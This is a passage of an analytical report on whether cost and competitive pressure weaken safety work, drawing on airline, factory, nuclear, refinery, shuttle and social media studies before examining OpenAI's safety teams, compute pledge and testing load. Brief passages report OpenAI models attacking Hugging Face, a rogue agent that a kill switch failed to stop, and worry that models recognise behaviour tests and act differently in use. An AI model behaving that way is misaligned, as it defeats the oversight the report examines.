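where D is the number of flights, m is the airline's operating margin (profit as a share of sales) in the previous year, and β is the effect she wanted to estimate. The other factors include the length of flights, the share that were international and the year. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits.

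Rose's estimate of β was −0.97, so an increase in the margin of 7.6 percentage points, a typical swing, went with about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights, or one fewer accident in every four million flights. The estimate is weak on its own, since chance would produce one as large about 7% of the time if profits had no effect. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that some airlines simply have good managers who both make money and avoid accidents.

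The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in her sample, with no clear link among the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may have watched them more closely. She also looked at incidents, dangerous events that stop short of an accident. Among small airlines, a margin one point higher went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents, but among large ones, higher profits went with more. The second result is hard to interpret, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one.

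A later study by Madsen suggests a different pattern. According to Brigham Young University, it covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Rose couldn't have found this pattern, because her model assumes that more profit always moves the accident rate in the same direction. If Madsen is right, the most worrying airlines are those that can still reach their profit goal by saving a little more.

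### Factories short of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw studied injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical swing, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. The average workplace had about 41 injuries a year per 1,000 employees, so this is roughly two more injuries per 1,000 employees.

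Debt predicted injuries for at least two years afterwards, but injuries didn't predict later debt, which makes it less likely that the accidents caused the borrowing. Even so, Cohn and Wardlaw don't treat this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. A change in what a company makes, for example, might lead it both to borrow more and to have more accidents.

Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that left some companies with more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 the credit crisis made it hard to replace loans that were coming due. Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses. For each event, they compared affected workplaces with similar ones that the event hardly touched.

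| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injuries | Change for a typical swing in cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | Owned by companies with foreign profits | about 2% fewer | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis | Owned by companies with much debt due within a year | about 3% more | 11.9% more |
| Oil prices | Non-oil sites owned by oil companies | about 3% fewer for each 2.7-fold price rise | 8.4% fewer |

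Cohn and Wardlaw emphasise the figures in the last column, but these are extrapolations. The tax holiday and the credit crisis changed companies' cash by less than a third of a typical swing, so the measured changes in injuries were only 2 or 3%.

The three tests also vary in quality. Injury trends at the affected workplaces already differed from those in the comparison group before the credit crisis, and the oil test covers only 19 companies. The tax holiday is the cleanest test, although in one of the two statistical models its effect was no longer significant when the comparison was restricted to workplaces in the same industry. The results are persuasive because they point the same way across three events that mostly affected different companies.

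The injuries were expensive for the companies too. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, using many assumptions, that each injury lowered a company's value by about $99,000, so two more injuries per 1,000 employees cost about $200 per employee. A company that saved less than that by cutting safety would lose money unless cash was worth much more to it now than later. The model of scarce cash explains such cuts in this way.

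Lenders can add to the pressure. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, the lender gains the power to demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies in this position and attributes worse safety for ordinary employees to the cost-cutting that followed.

### Companies that only just meet their forecasts

A company with plenty of cash can still be under pressure to meet profit forecasts. In early 2005, eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed analysts' forecast for the previous quarter by one cent a share. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) matched company accounts with injury data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. It compared companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group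 matters because earlier research had found that such companies more often adjust their spending or accounts to reach the forecast.

Those companies had injury rates about 12% higher, according to the researchers' summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Injuries were higher where the companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where employees had produced more. The difference was smaller in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

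These patterns fit the idea that managers cut safety when they don't expect to bear the consequences. The study can't show that the forecast caused the injuries, since a company that only just reaches its target may also be badly run or unusually busy. But it is consistent with Madsen's finding that airlines had more accidents when their results were close to their goals.

The effects in all these studies are much smaller than the doubling of risk in the earlier one-company model. That isn't surprising, because the model doubled the value of cash and had no safety regulator. The companies in the studies mostly went through ordinary ups and downs, and the law required them to take some precautions however little money they had.

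### Why nuclear plants didn't get worse

From the late 1990s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with state-controlled prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to make money.

An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors. It compares how safety changed at reactors that were sold with how it changed over the same years at reactors that weren't. The sold reactors had 17% fewer unplanned shutdowns and power changes, 46% fewer fires and 35% fewer serious enforcement actions by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission than they would have had without the sale. Workers' average exposure to radiation fell by 18%. These estimates are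 imprecise because such events are rare. The data can't rule out a 6% rise in unplanned shutdowns and power changes, but they make a large deterioration in safety unlikely.

The new owners also ran the reactors for more of the year, which gave problems more time to occur. Unplanned shutdowns and power changes per unit of electricity generated fell by 28%, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

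Hausman explains this by the cost of an outage. Most of a nuclear plant's costs are fixed and come when it is built, so the owner still bears them when the plant is idle. Running a nuclear plant costs 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, and running a fossil-fuel steam plant costs 4.05 cents. If the market price equals the fossil plant's cost, the nuclear owner earns 1.88 cents per kilowatt-hour above running costs. An average reactor produces about 19 million kilowatt-hours a day, so an outage costs roughly $360,000 a day, or almost $11 million a month, excluding repairs.

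A utility with controlled prices lost less from an outage because it could often charge its customers for the replacement power, while the new owner had to bear the loss. Much of the maintenance that prevents outages also prevents accidents, so after the sale a company that cared only about profit had a stronger reason to do it. In the one-company model, the sale raised L, the part of the loss that the company itself bears.

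This argument applies only to the kinds of safety that keep the plant running. Guarding the site and storing used fuel don't produce electricity, and an owner could neglect them for years without an outage. The regulator makes up for much of this because it can shut down an unsafe plant, which would lose the owner revenue. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant that is about to close and has no future profits to protect. She also couldn't measure the most important risk, that of a meltdown.

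To check whether the new owners were hiding more of their problems, Hausman counted how often the regulator caught plants withholding information or punishing employees who raised concerns. Both were rarer at the sold plants. A more serious limitation here is that the new owners weren't short of money. Their plants earned large operating profits, so the study shows that a strong profit motive needn't harm safety, but it provides little evidence about owners who can't pay for repairs.

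### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated for two years. Its chair, Merritt (2007), told Congress that cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe.

BP acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. Shortly afterwards, its chief executive ordered an across-the-board 25% cut in fixed spending, which Merritt called particularly imprudent for a site so old and in such poor condition. In 2003, BP's own auditors described a "checkbook mentality" at the refinery, meaning that managers spent the money on hand instead of asking for enough to deal with the risks they had identified. The NZ Herald reports that executives ordered another 25% cut in 2004.

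The investigators traced the effects of the cuts to the control room. The refinery's training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. One operator had to run three processing units from a single control board. A staffing review had recommended a second operator whenever one of the units restarted, but managers didn't assign one. On the day of the explosion, workers restarting that unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge showed the level falling and an alarm failed to sound. The liquid escaped through an old drum that vented into the open air. Amoco and BP had passed up several chances to connect the drum to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely.

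Cost was only part of the explanation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists safety culture, regulatory oversight, process safety metrics and human factors as its key issues. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports that the investigators also criticised OSHA for failing to enforce its rules on hazardous chemicals at refineries. In *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, Dittrick (2007) notes that the investigators traced some of the cost-cutting to the 1990s, before BP owned the site, and that BP disagreed with parts of the report without saying which. The across-the-board cut presumably also applied to BP sites that never had such a disaster, so it can't be a sufficient explanation.

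OSHA had concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. A refinery can have few falls and sprains and still be close to an explosion, because preventing explosions takes different precautions. The factory studies have the same weakness. They count mostly ordinary injuries, so they could miss a company that stopped testing its alarms but still kept its floors dry.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) recommended that regulators require refineries and chemical plants to assess how mergers, reorganisations, job cuts and budget cuts affect safety.

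### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, concluded that the foam had made a hole that let in hot gas during the return.

Its report begins the history of the accident long before the launch. The shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA, the American space agency, had cut the programme's workforce and given more work to contractors. The safety staff who were supposed to challenge the programme's managers depended on the programme for funding, so cost and schedule pressure could influence their judgment without anyone intending it.

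NASA had also promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, partly to show that it could control the station's costs. In October 2002, foam from another shuttle's tank struck one of its booster rockets. A full investigation could have delayed later flights, and managers let them continue while engineers studied the problem. The board thought the deadline might have influenced this decision. During Columbia's flight, engineers tried to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers had already decided that foam wasn't a danger to the shuttle and didn't pursue the pictures.

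The board named years of tight resources as one root of the accident, along with schedule pressure, compromises in the shuttle's original design, shifting priorities and NASA's culture, but it didn't trace the foam loss to a budget cut. Tanks had shed foam since the first shuttle flight in 1981, well before the cuts of the 1990s, and the managers didn't turn down the pictures to save money. Tight budgets explain the safety staff's weak position and some of the hurry better than they explain the managers' confidence, which came more from earlier flights that had lost foam and returned safely.

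The board proposed an independent technical engineering authority to separate safety decisions from this pressure. The authority would set the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, analyse hazards and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not be responsible for the programme's schedule or costs. Under this arrangement, a manager who wanted to keep flying after a foam strike would have needed permission from people whose budget didn't depend on the launch.

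### Layoffs at social media companies

Social media companies are more like AI companies than refineries are. Their trust and safety staff write rules about harmful content, build software to find it, and review what users report. Several companies cut these staff in the layoffs that began in 2022. The best-documented case is Twitter, now X, which Elon Musk bought that October. A week later he dismissed about half of its employees and said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

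Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to make X disclose staffing figures, which it published in January 2024. Between Elon Musk's purchase of the company and the end of May 2023, X's trust and safety staff fell by 30% worldwide. The number of trust and safety engineers fell by 80%, and the number of moderators X employed directly fell by 52%. Over roughly the same period, X's typical response time to reports of hateful content rose by 20% for public posts and 75% for private messages.

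The share of engineers lost was much larger than the 30% total. Losing moderators makes reports wait longer almost immediately, but after losing engineers, the software that finds harmful content may keep working for a while before falling behind as users learn to avoid detection. Response times wouldn't show that decline or whether moderators' decisions became less accurate.

In 2025 Daniel Hickey and colleagues reported in the journal PLOS ONE that the weekly rate of hate speech on X was about 50% higher in the months after Elon Musk bought the company than in the months before. The layoffs can't explain the whole increase, because it began shortly before he took over. X also changed its rules and restored thousands of banned accounts, which would probably have increased hate speech even with a full staff, so the slower responses are better evidence of what the layoffs did.

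### What transfers to AI companies

Rapid growth doesn't guarantee that AI companies will protect safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when metal prices did. When a mine's cash flow rose but the value of its output didn't, injuries fell. Higher prices also brought in cash, but they raised the value of the metal a mine gave up for each hour spent on safety, and that effect was stronger.

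Leading AI companies are in much the same position, because they are short of chips even while their revenue is growing fast. The mining result is therefore probably a better guide to their behaviour than Cohn and Wardlaw's result about debt, which applies more to a small developer running out of money. The comparison with mining is still loose, because a company can move a chip from an evaluation to a training run and back within hours, while a mine or refinery needs years to replace neglected equipment.

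Caskey and Ozel's finding may become more relevant when AI companies sell shares to the public, because analysts will then publish profit forecasts and managers will know how much it can cost to narrowly miss one.

The nuclear result applies to AI where a safety failure interrupts the business. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is dangerous and also hard to sell, and OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 showed that an incident can stop valuable work, so companies have their own reasons to prevent such failures. They have much less reason to improve a filter for questions about biological weapons, because a dangerous answer wouldn't interrupt their service. That filter is more like the storage of used nuclear fuel, which needs a regulator. AI companies have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has inspectors at each site, and OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves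 when to pause and resume.

Danger also raises a factory's wage bill, because employees in risky jobs tend to demand higher pay. Cohn and Wardlaw think this accounts for a significant part of what an injury costs a company. AI companies may not face the same cost, because people outside the company who might suffer from its mistakes don't negotiate wages with it.

The hardest difference to overcome is the shortage of data. Rose had 726 yearly records from airlines, with nearly 1,000 accidents among them, and her main estimate was still uncertain. Five AI companies would produce 15 such records in three years. If a budget cut doubled one company's average from one serious incident a year to two, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing no more than one the following year. By the time anyone had enough years of data to be sure, the company would have replaced its models and checks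 several times.

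## Have AI companies cut the teams and compute promised to safety?

AI companies don't have long accident records like airlines do, but journalists have reported on what happened to their safety teams, especially at OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI. Ten months later it closed the team it had set up to lead that research, and it has since reorganised several other teams. These events are good evidence that OpenAI gave some safety work less than it had led people to expect, but much weaker evidence that it cut its total safety spending, because almost nobody outside the company has seen its budgets from before and after.

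### The 2023 pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, aimed to solve the problem in four years. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

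The words "secured to date" fix the total at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That probably included chips it had reserved but not yet received, though the company gave no number. How the compute would be spread over time is less clear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

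OpenAI was also vague about who would get the compute. In its announcement, it promised the compute to "this effort" right after introducing the team, but elsewhere promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said "many teams" would contribute. Either way, OpenAI treated existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT as separate.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the first year, and tripled its use every year after that. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing at about that rate. The table shows how many units safety would get each year under each reading of the pledge, with the share of that year's compute in brackets.

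| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute OpenAI uses | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in year 4 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of all compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

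The most generous reading of the promise would give safety research 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The phrase "secured to date" rules out the most generous reading, but a casual reader could easily take the promise that way. If OpenAI spread 20 units evenly over the four years, it would keep its promise exactly while safety research's share of its compute fell by 96%.

### What the Superalignment team received

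Six people familiar with the team told Kahn of Fortune that it never got anything close to the promised amount. It had to request chips through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget rounds, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one of the six said the lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

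The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The sixth said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be partly right, but they suggest different causes. If most of the refusals came after the dismissal, the team may have been refused compute because Sutskever had lost his influence, and this might have happened even if the company had plenty of chips.

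All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike publicly made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

A more specific figure came out two years later, in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes the investigation as drawing on memos by OpenAI staff. According to Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team got only about 1 to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. If that is a share of the chips, the team's share of actual computation was even lower, because older chips do less work per hour.

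In the example, 1 or 2 units in the first year would be a fifth or two-fifths of the 5 units due under an even split, and at most a tenth of the 20 units due if the pledge meant 20 units every year. But it would be on schedule if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. The statement that the team never came close to 20% doesn't show that OpenAI was behind schedule, because an even split wouldn't have come close either.

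I find it hard to believe that the company planned to deliver most of the chips in 2026 or 2027. If that had been the plan, it would have had every reason to tell the researchers when they complained, and it closed the team within a year.

The team lost a claim on future chips that OpenAI had promised it. It had never received those chips, and no budget had ever recorded the claim, so this was still not a budget cut in the ordinary sense.

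### OpenAI's claim that it kept its word

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Their letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, asked the company to describe its steps if the answer was yes, and to give the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% of its compute for safety "over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman wrote in a post, which NDTV reproduces, that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

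That purpose is much broader than the one in the announcement, and it makes the pledge easy to keep. In the example, the whole promise comes to 20 units of compute, and OpenAI uses 2,700 units in the fourth year. Even if it had used none for safety in the first three years, it could keep the promise by using 0.74% of the fourth year's compute for safety work of any kind. For comparison, Anthropic measured safety's share of its research compute at 6% in July 2026.

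The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI's claim may well be literally true. Outsiders can't check it without knowing how much compute the company had secured in 2023 and how much it has used for safety since. I think OpenAI probably broke the promise that the Superalignment researchers thought it had made to them, though it may still meet its written commitment.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the running cost of OpenAI's expanded monitors. This 20% is separate from the 2023 pledge, but it does show that one kind of safety spending is rising.

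### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

After Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then set out an approach that relied more on testing models in development and less on theories about controlling future ones. This shifted the focus from safety research to safety checks, so the tests on OpenAI's next model might even have improved, and any loss in safety would come later.

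Many of the researchers left anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

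If OpenAI didn't replace the 14 people who left, it saved their salaries without deciding to cut anything. Kokotajlo's estimate doesn't show whether it replaced them. He had left in April, so he must have relied on former colleagues to count the later departures. His count also leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing products. He told Goldman that some of the people who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

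OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team later in 2024. The team had advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. NeuronFeed quotes her as saying that the company was "very research-focused" when she joined and became more focused on products over time. Her complaint is about priorities, which a company can change even when it has plenty of money. In early 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which worked on the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone.

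The dispute over the Preparedness team matters more for safety checks, because this team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

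Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, such as biological and cyber threats. The two accounts differ on whether that arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team.

There is also little sign that OpenAI saved money by disbanding its preparedness team. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts", but Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February, stayed to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

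Under the new arrangement, a biologist who sits with the engineers building biological safeguards may find problems sooner than one on a separate team. But dangers that span several fields could be missed. For example, a model might be only fairly good at hacking and biology, but good enough at both to break into a laboratory and use what it finds there. A specialist in each field could judge the model acceptable, so someone would still have to combine their results. In OpenAI's account that is presumably Jain's job, so the arrangement depends heavily on how many people she has to do it.

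OpenAI changed its safety leadership in the same month. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that Johannes Heidecke would step down as head of safety and that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over his role. An executive with both jobs can move chips to safety quickly, but can also move them away with no equally senior colleague to object. Kahn's sources thought the Superalignment team had suffered from this lack of a powerful advocate once Sutskever was gone.

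Adnkronos calls Preparedness the third safety unit to disappear in two years, although the same article names three earlier ones. Such counts are of little use because they depend on which teams qualify as safety teams and give a group of five the same weight as a group of 50.

### Microsoft, Meta and a comparison of the cases

Microsoft made the clearest cut. In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that the company had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team, which helped product designers apply Microsoft's responsible AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft replied that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI. If both accounts are true, Microsoft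 closed the team while increasing its responsible AI staff overall.

The news site The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to its generative AI products. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI development. Unlike Preparedness, these two teams dealt more with fairness and everyday harm than with catastrophes.

| Date | Team | What happened to the staff | Signs of cost pressure | Stated reason or reply |
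|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | About 7 dismissed, after most had moved in 2022 | Layoffs of 10,000 people | More people worked on responsible AI overall |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Most moved to AI products | Push to build generative AI | Investment in safe AI would continue |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | About 25 moved | Refused requests for chips | More emphasis on testing; pledge covers the whole company |
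| Late 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Moved to other teams | Shift towards products | Its head, Miles Brundage, wanted to work outside the industry |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Moved to other teams | Resources moving to ChatGPT | Routine reorganisation |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Duties moved, apparently without dismissals | "Streamlining" before a share sale | Team not disbanded; its leaders report to the head of safety |

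Microsoft's case is the oldest here and the only one in which a company dismissed a safety team as part of a general cost-cutting round. In the others, the company reassigned people and kept paying them. A reassigned researcher may continue the same work under another manager or end up building products, and outsiders can't tell which from the team's closure alone.

Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* also lists recent departures from Anthropic and xAI. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. A resignation like his lowers a team's budget only if the company doesn't fill the job.

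### Pressure from competitors

The best evidence that competition moved resources inside OpenAI concerns long-term research in general rather than safety in particular. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, who said that OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, and those who worked on something other than language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas.

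In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests. The timing fits competition better than a shortage of cash as an explanation, since OpenAI was growing fast, though a shortage of chips may also have contributed.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account and said that long-term research still took up most of the company's compute and investment. His statement doesn't quite contradict theirs, because long-term research could fall from 80% of compute to 60%, for example, and still be the majority. Chen may also count long-term work on language models, which the employees described as the part that was doing well.

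The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also felt neglected, and safety teams may not have lost out at all. Safety research on language models may even have fared better than image and video work, because it concerned the product the company was trying to improve. Andrea Vallone, who worked on model policy, was among those who left over the shift, but employees' complaints about being refused credits concerned work outside language models.

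Altman was still telling employees to drop "side quests" in the months before the Preparedness reorganisation, according to Engadget. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at about $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from $24 billion at the end of 2025. The same article says Anthropic was growing even faster, and OpenAI was preparing for a share sale that could value it at up to $1 trillion. A company in that position may want to show investors a simpler structure, even if the change saves little money.

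### David Robinson's criticism

In October 2026 David Robinson, a senior employee who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years, argued that the company's safety work was inadequate, but he did not claim that anyone had cut it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

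Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", mainly attacks iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he said this approach had worked well for chatbots. He thinks it doesn't work for agents that act in the world, because a single mistake can do much more damage.

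He wants redundancy instead, like that in aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his call for "careful, time-consuming planning". He also worries that the newest models may recognise a behaviour test and do well on it, then act differently in real use. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* lists two of his examples of the reactive approach failing: the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" didn't stop a rogue agent.

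Robinson's argument could be right even if OpenAI's safety budget has grown every year, because the work needed to keep its agents safe may have grown faster. He was well placed to see this, because the person who writes the safety report learns what the testers didn't have time to do. But he gives his judgment of how much care is enough, without figures for staff or testing time, so his account can't show whether spending rose or fell.

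OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It did both in 2026, at considerable cost. Robinson could reply that the pauses came after incidents, which is the pattern he objects to.

### Dismissals over confidentiality

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers, whom press reports named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Korbak, however, said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before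 its short-term interests.

Neither side claims that OpenAI dismissed the three employees to save money, so the dismissals aren't evidence of a budget cut and don't belong in the table above. They could still weaken safety checks if other employees became afraid to speak frankly to outside testers, as the three warned in an open letter. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

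OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024, accusing them of leaking information, and the reports do not mention any cost savings. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* names them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had already moved from that team to other work.

### Growth that nobody reports

News outlets report when a company closes a safety team, but usually not when it hires for one. Suppose a company has ten safety teams of 20 people. In one year it closes two of them, cutting 40 jobs, and adds eight people to each of the other eight. People who follow the news would learn about the closures and lost jobs, but not that the company's safety staff grew from 200 to 224. If its total workforce doubled in the same year, they also wouldn't learn that safety's share of the staff fell by 44%.

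Small cuts can go just as unnoticed. The public learned that OpenAI had refused its Superalignment team's requests for compute only after the team's leaders had resigned, and it almost never hears about an unfilled vacancy.

OpenAI's contracts probably kept some complaints from becoming public as well. Until 2024, the company made departing employees promise not to criticise it, and they risked losing their shares if they broke that promise. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision about shares and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The company later told the senators that it would stop enforcing promises not to criticise it in most cases. Former employees have criticised OpenAI more openly since then, perhaps partly because they are freer to speak. A rise in criticism between 2022 and 2026 is therefore poor evidence that safety got worse.

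OpenAI's larger monitoring bill and Anthropic's temporary transfer of product engineers to security and related work are some signs of growth in safety resources. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI also said, in its 9 October 2026 statement about the three dismissals, that it was finalising contracts with external safety assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will examine how OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitors work.

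None of this replaces a staff count. Outside assessors can find problems that employees miss or don't want to report, but they don't do the daily work of building and running tests. A fair comparison for the Preparedness team, whether or not OpenAI still calls it a team, would need the number of people who worked on each catastrophic risk in June 2026 and in the autumn, the compute they had, and the number of models they had to test.

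## Can checks weaken while the safety budget stays the same?

A safety team's checks can get weaker even if it keeps the same staff and computing power. Testers can spend less time on each model, or test fewer models for fewer kinds of harm. The company can accept weaker evidence that a model is safe, or loosen the rules on what it must do after a bad result. None of these changes has to show up in the safety budget, and shorter tests and looser rules also reduce delays.

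### Less time for each model

Suppose a company has 10 testers who each work 1,800 hours a year, and it releases four models a year, so each model gets 4,500 hours of testing. The company then doubles the team to 20 and quadruples its releases to 16. Each model now gets 2,250 hours, half as many as before, although the testing budget has doubled. With the original 10 testers, each model would get 1,125 hours.

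The time left to look for problems nobody has thought of shrinks even faster. If standard tests and paperwork take 1,500 hours per model, that time falls by three quarters after the expansion, from 3,000 hours per model to 750. The loss is smaller if most of the 16 releases are minor updates that share the same weaknesses.

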